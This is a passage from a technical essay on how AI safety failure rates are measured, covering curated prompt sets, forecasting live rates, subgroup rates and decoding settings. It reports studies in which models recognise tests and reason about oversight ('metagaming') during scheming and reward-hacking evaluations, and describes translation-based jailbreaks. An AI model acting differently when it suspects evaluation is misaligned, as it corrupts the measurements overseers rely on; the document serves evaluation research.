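2. They removed near-duplicates.
3. They removed prompts that nine well-known "sentinel" models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, readily answered.
4. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the remaining prompts into the six categories.
5. They read what was left and rejected prompts that were vague, unanswerable or likely to draw out dangerous information.

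Every prompt in the final set also had to be one that a non-expert with internet access could answer well within an hour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes its Challenging Prompts as conversations from real traffic, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling ideally. They replaced an easier "Standard" set. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that its recent models were close to perfect on that set.

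Both sets therefore depend on how earlier models behaved. StrongREJECT keeps prompts that models refused, so the sentinel models should do well on it unless someone adds a jailbreak. Challenging Prompts are conversations that models handled badly, so OpenAI's older models should do poorly on them. Neither result shows how often those models fail with ordinary users.

Selecting prompts on which a model has failed can also make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a team tests 1,000 conversations on which a model fails 1% of the time and 10 on which it fails half the time. With one response to each, the team will find about 15 failures, 10 from the first group and 5 from the second. If it runs the same model again on those 15 conversations, the failure rate will be only about 17%, down from 100%.

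When a curated prompt set is used to compare a new model with an old one, the old model should be rerun alongside the new one. The set will still be harder for the old model if the prompts were chosen because earlier models failed on them, as with Anthropic's transcripts of Opus 4.6's failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two older models refuse less often than Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and says this is expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models.

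### What the percentage measures

A score on a curated set C of n prompts is a plain average of their query-level failure probabilities:

R(C) = (1/n) · Σ p(x), summed over the prompts in C

Like a rate from synthetic prompts, this is a conditional rate, here given that the input is one of the n prompts. Suppose a share w of real traffic resembles the set closely enough that the model fails on it at the same average rate. The deployment rate is then

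R(D) = w · R(C) + (1 − w) · R(rest)

where R(rest) is the failure rate on all other traffic. The two rates are equal only if w is 1 or if the model fails just as often on everything else. The test measures neither w nor R(rest). GPT-5.4, for example, failed on 21% of the harassment prompts in Challenging Prompts, while graders flagged harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 live responses. If all of those live failures came from inputs like the ones in the set, such inputs would make up about 0.3% of traffic. If half came from elsewhere, the share would be 0.15%.

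The weights within the set are arbitrary too. In AdvBench, one of StrongREJECT's sources, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that failed on all 24 and no others would have a failure rate of 4.6%. Merging the 24 into a single prompt would lower the model's failure rate to 0.2%.

Test conditions also differ from deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company runs Challenging Prompts on the model alone, without the additional safeguards applied to users' conversations. The card also says that error rates on the set do not represent average production traffic.

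The grader can matter as much as the prompts. StrongREJECT's grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is, so the average over the set is not the fraction of prompts that failed. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. A rule that counted every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack overstated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's grader overstated them by 0.01. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the grader or the number of attempts could change how attacks ranked on the same 50 requests.

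### A line through three models

The simplest way to convert a score on a curated prompt set into a deployment rate is to divide it by a constant. OpenAI's test for gender stereotypes uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be ten times as difficult as standard traffic, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate how biased the model's answers would be in typical use. No single divisor would work for Challenging Prompts, because the gap between the score and the deployment rate differs so much between categories.

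Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion. For each category they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log q = α · log x + β

Here x is the share of Challenging Prompts on which a model failed, and q is its failure rate in live traffic. The intercept β allows for the large gap between the two rates, and the slope α measures how strongly they move together. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as often on the set also fails twice as often in deployment. If α is 0, the set score doesn't help predict the deployment rate. The researchers estimated α and β by least squares from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put GPT-5.4's score into the formula.

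These fits are weak evidence because each line has two parameters and only three points. Two points determine a line exactly, which leaves one to test whether the relationship is real. Refitting the harassment line from the published figures gives a slope of 0.43 with a 95% confidence interval from about −23 to +23, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship, including none.

The table shows the slopes from the same refit and the resulting forecasts (rates per 100,000 responses). "Simulation" is the deployment simulation forecast.

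| Category | Slope α | Forecast from the line | Simulation | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 0.2 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 0.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.6 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | −1.0 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
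| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | undetermined | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Two slopes are negative. For sexual content, the line implies that a model that fails twice as often on the set will fail about half as often in deployment. The correlation across the three points is −0.99, but three unrelated points line up this well about one time in ten, so one such case among eight fitted lines is no surprise. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the sexual prompts, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that the live rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9. Instead it rose to 110.2. Simply assuming that the live rate would rise with the set score would have predicted the right direction.

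Non-violent wrongdoing has a different problem, because its forecast depends heavily on how a count of zero is adjusted. The three earlier models failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of those prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers used a standard adjustment that adds half a failure to each count, which gave a forecast of 0.7. Adding a whole failure instead would have given about 1.2. The live rate was 11.4.

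### How the forecasts compared

In one of two comparisons, Williams and colleagues tested whether Challenging Prompts and deployment simulation predicted the direction in which the live rate changed from one model to the next. They checked whether the set score and the simulated rate each rose or fell when the live rate did, which didn't require the fitted line. Three launches and nine categories gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the live rate changed by at least 1.5x. Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 7 of those 13 and deployment simulation in 12.

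Extremism accounts for three of the six misses, violent wrongdoing for two, and sexual content for one. Every model scored zero on the extremism prompts, and the researchers counted a tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts were right on 7 of the 10 remaining large changes and deployment simulation on 9, a much smaller gap. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts were right 9 times and deployment simulation 8 times. The 13 large changes come from only three launches, so they are weaker evidence than 13 independent trials would be.

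For rates, the researchers used the same likelihood score and sign test as in their comparison with GPT-5.2's old rates. Deployment simulation beat the fitted lines in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047).

The p-value was 0.135 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April ones. It rose to 0.047 after the team corrected its mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the correction made that set look better. The researchers say the final result should not be called confirmatory, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The correction counted against their own method, but a p-value loses its usual meaning once a team knows the outcome, because the results can influence which mistakes people look for.

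Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for 97% of deployment simulation's total advantage in score. The fitted slope had the wrong sign for sexual content, and GPT-5.4 scored zero on the curated set for the other two. Each method did better in three of the remaining six categories. The published scores also imply that the fitted lines did worse overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The result is therefore strong evidence against this conversion, but weaker evidence that the set contains no useful information. A conversion fitted to ten or twenty models might do better, if the graders and the traffic stayed stable long enough to collect that data.

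### Zero on the set, not zero in traffic

A perfect score on a curated prompt set may reveal little about a model's failure rate in deployment. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all failed on 0% of the extremism prompts, but their live rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. The first three rates are each based on a handful of flagged responses, so the differences among them could be noise. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on about 32 flagged responses in roughly 700,000, which is too many to dismiss as noise.

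Three identical scores cannot determine a slope, so any slope the procedure produces comes from the half-failure adjustment. The procedure's forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 was dozens of times too low.

A model with a real weakness can still show no failures on a small prompt set. If the extremism portion held 40 prompts, zero failures would only rule out an average failure rate above about 7% on prompts like those. The live failures may also have come from requests unlike any in the set. The extremism prompts did eventually produce failures, at a rate of 7.5% for the new model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

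### When the model can tell it is a test

Recognisable test prompts can distort a failure rate even if their subject matter is realistic, because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured how easy their usual tests were to recognise. They collected GPT-5.2's responses from six groups of tests, live traffic and a deployment simulation. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real use or an evaluation, and another monitor checked the model's reasoning for signs of metagaming.

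In a March 2026 post, OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have. A model told not to use code for a calculation might, for example, reason about whether anyone could see it using code anyway. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, since a model can reason about who is watching without deciding whether the situation is real.

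| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

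Scheming tests check whether a model will covertly pursue its own aims, and reward-hacking tests check whether it will cheat to get a good score. In every test group, the detector labeled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as evaluations. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations were nearly indistinguishable from real use.

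Each group's figure depends on its mix of tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts came from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, and 96% of those contained metagaming. The monitor found no metagaming in three of the other fourteen scheming tests. Giving all fifteen equal weight lowers the group's figure from 62% to about 18%.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. The detector identified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but the monitor found metagaming in only 1.46% of them. A model may have little reason to think about oversight while solving a mathematics problem.

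A model's ability to recognise tests can heavily bias its measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the test scenarios, its measured failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%. A successor with the same two misbehaviour rates that recognises 90% of the test scenarios has a measured rate of 1.9%, so it looks more than twice as safe. But if neither model suspects a test in deployment, both misbehave in 10% of such situations.

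A model that recognises a test can also make the measured failure rate too high. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly realise it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Its researchers found high rates of metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that the true failure rate is always higher than the measured one.

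The evidence that metagaming changes behaviour is suggestive. A monitor rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests and 50.5 on the scheming tests, compared with 0.08 in live traffic. These ratings are one language model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card now uses the narrower term "oversight gaming" for acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

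None of the six groups was StrongREJECT or Challenging Prompts, so the detection figures don't transfer directly to either. StrongREJECT's prompts are single, direct requests for harmful material, which a model could probably recognise easily. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations and may be much harder to recognise, although OpenAI's selection process could have left its own cues. Running the same detector on both sets would test this.

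### What a curated set can do

Curated sets can cover situations that a random sample almost never contains. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. A person can write a prompt for that situation in an afternoon, even if no user has sent one like it yet.

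Curated prompt sets reduce the number of responses needed to study common failures. At GPT-5.4's live rate of 39 hateful responses per 100,000, an evaluator would need about 256,000 conversations to collect 100 examples. At its 5.7% rate on Challenging Prompts, about 1,750 responses would be enough. An evaluator can therefore use a curated set to train and check fixes, and can later use it as a stratum if there is a defensible estimate of how common such inputs are.

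Using the same prompts for every model keeps changes in traffic from affecting a comparison over time, but the graders and policies also have to stay fixed. In OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1's score on non-violent wrongdoing implies a failure rate of 16.3%. In the April card for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1's score implies a rate of 1.0%. OpenAI says that it evaluates the latest versions of older models and that scores may vary slightly, but a sixteenfold drop is much larger than that. The April card also shows the failure rate for hateful content rising from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. By July, the company had merged its hate and harassment categories and was warning readers against comparing scores across system cards. The safest comparison is therefore between models in the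 same table, scored by the same grader on the same version of the prompt set.

Fixed sets also become less informative over time. Once most models score near 100%, as they did on OpenAI's Standard set, the scores no longer distinguish them. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. Training on the prompts causes a similar problem. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.4 card that its tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) came from the same data as the training examples, so they don't show how the model would handle new attacks. For Astra, half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak set came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

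A curated set is easier to share than private logs, and StrongREJECT was designed for sharing. A non-expert could find a good answer to any of its prompts within an hour, so publishing a model's harmful responses adds little danger. StrongREJECT also avoids prompts with details of child abuse, torture and murder, so that other researchers would be willing to publish their results. These choices exclude the questions whose answers would do the most damage, so a model that refuses all 313 prompts could still help with something much worse.

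One harmful response to a curated prompt proves that a model can produce such a response under the tested settings. A curated set can also show that one model failed less often than another on the same prompts, or that a fix worked on the cases it was meant for. If a model answers each of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts once without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its average failure probability on those prompts is below about 1%. The failure probability on a single prompt could still be much higher. For example, a model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt 90% of the time and never failed on the others would have a 10% chance of passing this test.

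## Measuring the rate for particular groups of users

A model with a low average failure rate can still fail often for some of the people who use it. To check, an evaluator restricts the reference distribution to one group's queries and averages the query-level failure probability over them. As with a curated set, the overall rate R(D) is a weighted average, in which a group G's rate R(G) is weighted by the group's share of all queries. When that share is small, R(G) can be very high without raising R(D) much.

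### How an average hides a group

Suppose a group sends 0.2% of a service's queries, and the model fails on 500 per million of them and on 10 per million of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is 0.002 × 500 + 0.998 × 10, or about 11 per million. The group's failure rate is fifty times that of other users, yet the group raises the overall rate only from 10 to 11. If the group's rate doubled, the overall rate would rise to 12.

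Random sampling is also unlikely to reveal the problem. Among 100,000 random queries, about 200 come from the group, and at 500 failures per million, we expect 0.1 failures from them. Nine in ten such samples would therefore contain no failure from the group. Finding no failures in 200 queries only puts the group's rate below 3/200, or 1.5%, which is thirty times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 500 per million takes about 6,000 queries from the group, and an evaluator who samples at random must draw 3 million queries to get them.

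Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows the same pattern with broader topics. Anthropic found that the models generally performed much like their predecessors on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But they did worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. Because Anthropic had looked at the topics separately, it could change the system prompt on claude.ai, which it says largely dealt with these problems.

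### Finding the group's queries

The easiest way to pick out a group is to use attributes that the service already records, such as language, country, account age or number of active days. These cover every user, including people who reveal nothing about themselves in conversation. But they describe accounts, so a nine-year-old who borrows a parent's account is recorded with the parent's age. They also change too slowly to show that a user is in crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle mental health crises, distinguishes a crisis from a long-term disorder or diagnosis, so even a medical record wouldn't show who is currently in danger.

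An evaluator can identify members of a group from signs in their conversations. A classifier checks the text for its topic, for distress or for harmful intent, and the evaluator computes the failure rate on the flagged conversations. This method misses people who don't show the signs. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out that people may express distress indirectly or in metaphors, or hide it because of stigma. People who want help with a crime also have reasons to hide their intent.

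The classifier that assigns users to groups should read only the prefix. If it also reads the model's response and the user's reaction, it can label someone "distressed" because a bad answer upset them. The group's failure rate then rises even if the model treats people who arrive distressed no worse than anyone else.

The evaluator can also give a simulator a persona so that it writes like a member of the group. This works for groups that no log contains, and it avoids replaying real people's worst moments. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. However, the evaluator can't learn from a persona how many such people use the product, and the simulator writes what a language model predicts they would write. Since simulated users differ from real ones in known ways, a persona-based rate is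 more reliable for comparing models than for forecasting what a group will experience.

### When the classifier is usually right

Suppose the evaluator can identify the example group's queries only from their text, using a classifier. The classifier flags 90% of the group's queries (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's (its false-positive rate). In a million queries, 2,000 come from the group, and the classifier flags 1,800 of them. It also flags 9,980 of the other 998,000, so only about 15% of the flagged queries belong to the group. With failure rates of 500 per million for the group and 10 per million for everyone else, the measured rate is 0.153 × 500 + 0.847 × 10, or about 85 per million, which is about a sixth of the group's true rate.

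| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged queries that belong to the group | Measured rate per million (true rate 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 15% | 85 |
| 100% | 1% | 17% | 92 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 255 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 64% | 325 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 95% | 474 |

The estimate of a group's failure rate improves greatly when the classifier makes fewer false positives, but only slightly when it finds more of the group's members. An evaluator who wants a rate should therefore set a strict threshold, even though a team trying to reach people in danger would want a loose one. However, the members whom a strict classifier misses probably show subtler signs, which the model may miss too, so the measured failure rate may be too low.

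Hand-checking can repair some of the damage. If reviewers read a sample of flagged queries and find that a share π belongs to the group, the evaluator can solve for the group's rate:

R(G) = [ R(flagged) − (1 − π) · R(everyone else) ] / π

With π at 15.3%, this recovers 500 per million. If the reviewers estimate π at 25% instead, the result drops to about 310 per million, so the correction depends on an accurate hand-check. The correction also assumes that flagged members fail as often as missed ones.

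The same classifier also overestimates the group's size by a factor of about six, flagging 1.18% of queries when the true share is 0.2%. The two errors nearly cancel when the evaluator multiplies the group's share by its failure rate, because 1.18% of queries at 85 failures per million and 0.2% at 500 per million both come to about one failure per million queries overall. A forecast of the total number of failures can therefore be accurate even when the estimates of the group's size and risk are both far off.

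### People in crisis

The largest published counts come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates in October of that year:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

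The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. With more than 800 million weekly users, the first two rows come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Its February 2026 update puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week but gives no new shares.

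OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful fraction of these conversations. False positives distort the share of users more than the share of messages, because they fall on different people, while real signs tend to cluster in the same few people's messages. Suppose each person sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. If 0.01% of messages are flagged, only a tenth of those flags are errors. But the errors affect about 0.05% of users, which would be most of the total if 0.07% of users are flagged. OpenAI doesn't publish its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

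For live traffic from these groups, OpenAI published relative changes in the failure rate but not the rates themselves. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. On its difficult test conversations, failures fell from 73% to 8%, from 23% to 9%, and from 50% to 3%, respectively. For suicide and self-harm, the tests and the live estimate both show a roughly threefold improvement. For psychosis and mania, the improvement was ninefold on the tests but threefold in live traffic, so the tests would have been a poor guide to how much people in that group benefited.

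For self-harm, two figures give a rough upper limit on the failure rate for users at risk. Graders flagged self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 live GPT-5.4 responses, and OpenAI's earlier estimate implies that about 50 of every 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If every flagged response answered one of those messages, about 7% of the replies to them would have failed. The true share is probably lower, since some flagged responses must have answered other messages. The limit is rough because the two figures come from different months and different samples of traffic. Still, an overall rate of 0.0037% could mean a rate of several per cent for the people at most risk.

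In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is several times any of the shares OpenAI reported, but it is a share of conversations rather than messages, and the definition is broader.

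The researchers measured what they call disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation leads someone to hold distorted beliefs or to let the model make value-laden decisions for them. They found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. The rate was also higher for more vulnerable users.

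Part of the link between vulnerability and disempowerment potential may come from the method. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could score high on both. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure "moderate" agrees with "severe", and the boundary between those two levels defines the severe group.

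### Language

Translation was once an easy way around a model's safeguards. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

For the largest developers' models, that gap between languages seems to have mostly closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a rerun of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within 1% of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. MultiJail is an older public set, so developers may have trained on prompts like these. An average over three languages could also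 hide a weakness in one.

Smaller and open models seem to do worse in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful prompts in English and got no unsafe answers. The same prompts in five other languages drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that 18.7% of responses were unsafe overall, but the rate was 49.5% for a Qwen model and 20.7% for GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change of language will raise the unsafe rate by the same amount in different models.

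Grader errors can create a false difference in failure rates between languages or hide a real one. If a model fails 1% of the time in both English and another language, and the grader detects 90% of failures in English but only 60% in the other language, the measured rates are 0.9% and 0.6%. Speakers of the other language then appear to encounter fewer failures, when in fact the grader misses more of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test of hate-speech detection in Southeast Asian languages in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. In the Llama test, which was graded by an automatic classifier, Tagalog also had the lowest unsafe rate of the five languages, 6.7%. That may be a coincidence, but fluent speakers would have to check a sample of responses in each language to find out.

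### Age

An answer that suits an adult can be a failure when a child reads it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) built a test, KIDBench, from 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. They put each question to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with a detail that implied a child, and with an instruction giving the age range. A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria for children, such as simple language and sensible limits.

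With no cue that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. A cue that implied it raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and a stated age raised them by 1.67. The models therefore served children much better when the conversation indicated that the user was a child.

Identifying children by their cues can therefore underestimate the model's failure rate for children. If a model gives unsuitable answers to 8% of children's questions without a cue and 2% of those with one, and a quarter of the questions carry a cue, the rate for children as a whole is 6.5%. But the rate measured on questions found by a classifier that relies only on cues would be 2%, even with no false positives, because the same cues help the model answer suitably. Arif and colleagues noticed while collecting children's questions that many lack such cues. The stated-age score describes real children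 only in products that tell the model the user's age.

Cues improved some measures, but the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6% when the prompt implied that the user was a child. Answers in Urdu also scored significantly lower than answers in English, Mandarin or Hindi.

The same issue about what counts as a failure arises for older users. *GrandGuard* (2026) contains prompts that look harmless until one knows the user is elderly, and it counts a response as safe only if the response acknowledges the age-related risk and avoids the harm. A general-purpose grader would pass many answers that fail this rule. Comparing a group's rate under its own rule with everyone else's rate under a general rule therefore mixes the effects of different queries and different rules. Running both graders on both sets of queries separates them.

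There is little evidence on narrower age bands. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), four models had an average safety score of 0.715 with simulated users aged 6 to 8 and 0.797 with those aged 9 to 11. The suggested explanation is that safeguards fit the way older users write, but a simulator may also be worse at imitating a six-year-old. Disagreement between judges also adds noise. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed 85.3% of the time on whether answers were suitable, and clinicians who graded mental health responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A difference of a few points between groups means little unless the same judge scored both.

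### Level of activity

The best available comparison of light and heavy users measures task completion, which is only loosely related to safety. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active group of Bing Copilot users had a completion rate 19 percentage points higher than the least active group on summarisation tasks, and about 4 points higher on simple fact look-ups. The most active group also sent more messages per conversation and wrote more complex messages.

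Those gaps may reflect how people ask more than how well the model answers. When Hicke and Tomlinson checked the WildChat conversations that their classifier had labeled incomplete, most had no concrete task, and some users had only said "Hi". Two human annotators agreed on whether the task was completed in only 62% of the cases they checked.

In the Copilot data, people who later became heavy users already behaved differently early on, and differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within one person's history. This largely contradicts the idea that light users are beginners who will become heavy users. Copilot traffic as a whole changed mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. Account age therefore reflects both experience and the date of joining, and a failure rate for new accounts may reflect who is joining this month more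 than inexperience.

In WildChat, the activity groups differ far less, possibly because a heavy user with several IP addresses looks like several light users, which blurs the groups as a classifier's mistakes do.

Conversations from heavy users are also not fully independent observations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports that 2,032 long-term users started 59,017 of the 211,414 WildChat conversations in its initial set, or 28%. People also reuse their early phrasing, so a wording that triggers a failure for one user may do so repeatedly. An evaluator should compute the uncertainty by user and report how many people each group's rate is based on.

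### Which groups to measure, and who is missing

A group's failure rate is worth measuring separately if its users are likely to see more failures or be harmed more by them, and if someone could act on the result. Children and people in crisis qualify because failures can harm them more, even if the failures are no more frequent. Speakers of a language with little training data qualify because a model is likely to fail more often in that language, though measuring their rate is perhaps less urgent for a frontier model than for a small open one. A company can add groups that matter to its product, such as patients who have just left hospital.

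The data often lack the very people the evaluator wants to study:

- Developers' logs leave out those who refuse to share their data. The Copilot sample covers only the English-language interface, so it offers no rate for people who used the product in another language.
- Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Their screening step also lost about a tenth of the conversations that mattered to the study.
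- Public corpora attract an unusual audience, and LMSYS-Chat-1M can't support activity groups because it has no user identifiers.
- Arif and colleagues drew their questions from online posts by parents, teachers and childcare workers. Questions that children keep from adults would rarely reach such a source, and some of those may be the riskiest.

### The privacy cost of labels

Measuring a group requires deciding who belongs to it, and for users in crisis that means guessing about their health. With the classifier in the example, 85% of the users flagged as in crisis would be flagged wrongly. If the service stored these labels with the accounts, thousands of people would be mislabeled, and the correct labels would be more sensitive than the false ones. Age raises a similar problem, because a service that wants to identify children has to estimate the ages of adults too.

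Labels can also affect users directly. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use and plans to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive alerts. A false positive shifts a measured rate slightly, but if it triggers an alert, a parent or trusted contact is wrongly notified. Evaluators should keep the labels used for measurement separate from those used for alerts, and delete the measurement labels after computing the rate.

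Stronger privacy protection limits what an evaluator can learn. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool that gives researchers summaries of clustered conversations, and privacy rules limited their analysis to one transcript at a time, so they couldn't follow a person from week to week to look for signs of dependence on a chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson report only figures that cover more than 200 users. Under that rule, reporting a rate for a group that makes up 0.2% of users requires a sample of more than 100,000 people.

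### Searching many groups

An evaluator who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If 20 groups all have the same true rate and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The number of groups also grows quickly when user attributes are combined with each other and with topics. Ten languages, four age bands, three activity levels and 30 topics make 3,600 combinations, so a sample of 100,000 queries has an average of about 28 per combination.

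The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by m, the number of tests. Holm's method, which Arif and colleagues used, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

In the Llama test, the English prompts produced no unsafe answers and the Tagalog prompts produced five. If language made no difference, the chance that all five came from the same language would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight unsafe answers each, it is about 0.8%. With five languages to test, the Bonferroni threshold is 1%, so the differences from English are statistically significant for Swahili and Bengali but not for Tagalog. Tagalog may still have a higher failure rate than English, but 75 prompts are too few to tell.

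The 3/n limit for groups with no observed failures needs the same adjustment. For 100 such limits to all hold with 95% confidence, the evaluator has to use ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n. For a group with 200 queries, that raises the limit from 1.5% to 3.8%.

A search for the worst group will also tend to overstate that group's failure rate. If 100 groups each have 1,000 queries and a true rate of one failure per 1,000, there is an 85% chance that at least one group will show four or more failures, which is at least four times its true rate. The evaluator should therefore draw fresh queries from the worst group found and report the failure rate on those alone. Groups that were already a concern, such as children, should go on a short list written before anyone looks at the data, so that they don't have to meet the stricter standard of evidence that a long exploratory search requires.

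## Decoding settings, system prompts and tool environments as hidden parameters

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same prompts with the same grader and still report different failure rates. The usual cause is a hidden parameter, meaning a setting that affects the response but is not part of the user's prompt. The main ones are the decoding settings, the system prompt, and the tools the model can use.

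### How each setting enters the formula

A model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability π(v) to every possible next token v, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. Temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities:

π_T(v) = π(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ π(u)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more probable. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely token, which is greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.

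Suppose a model's first word settles whether it refuses a harmful request, and at T = 1 it refuses with probability 99.9%. The chance that it complies then depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting | Chance of complying |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.0001% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.005% |
| T = 1.0 | 0.1% |
| T = 1.5 | 1.0% |
| T = 1.0 with top-p of 0.95 | 0 |

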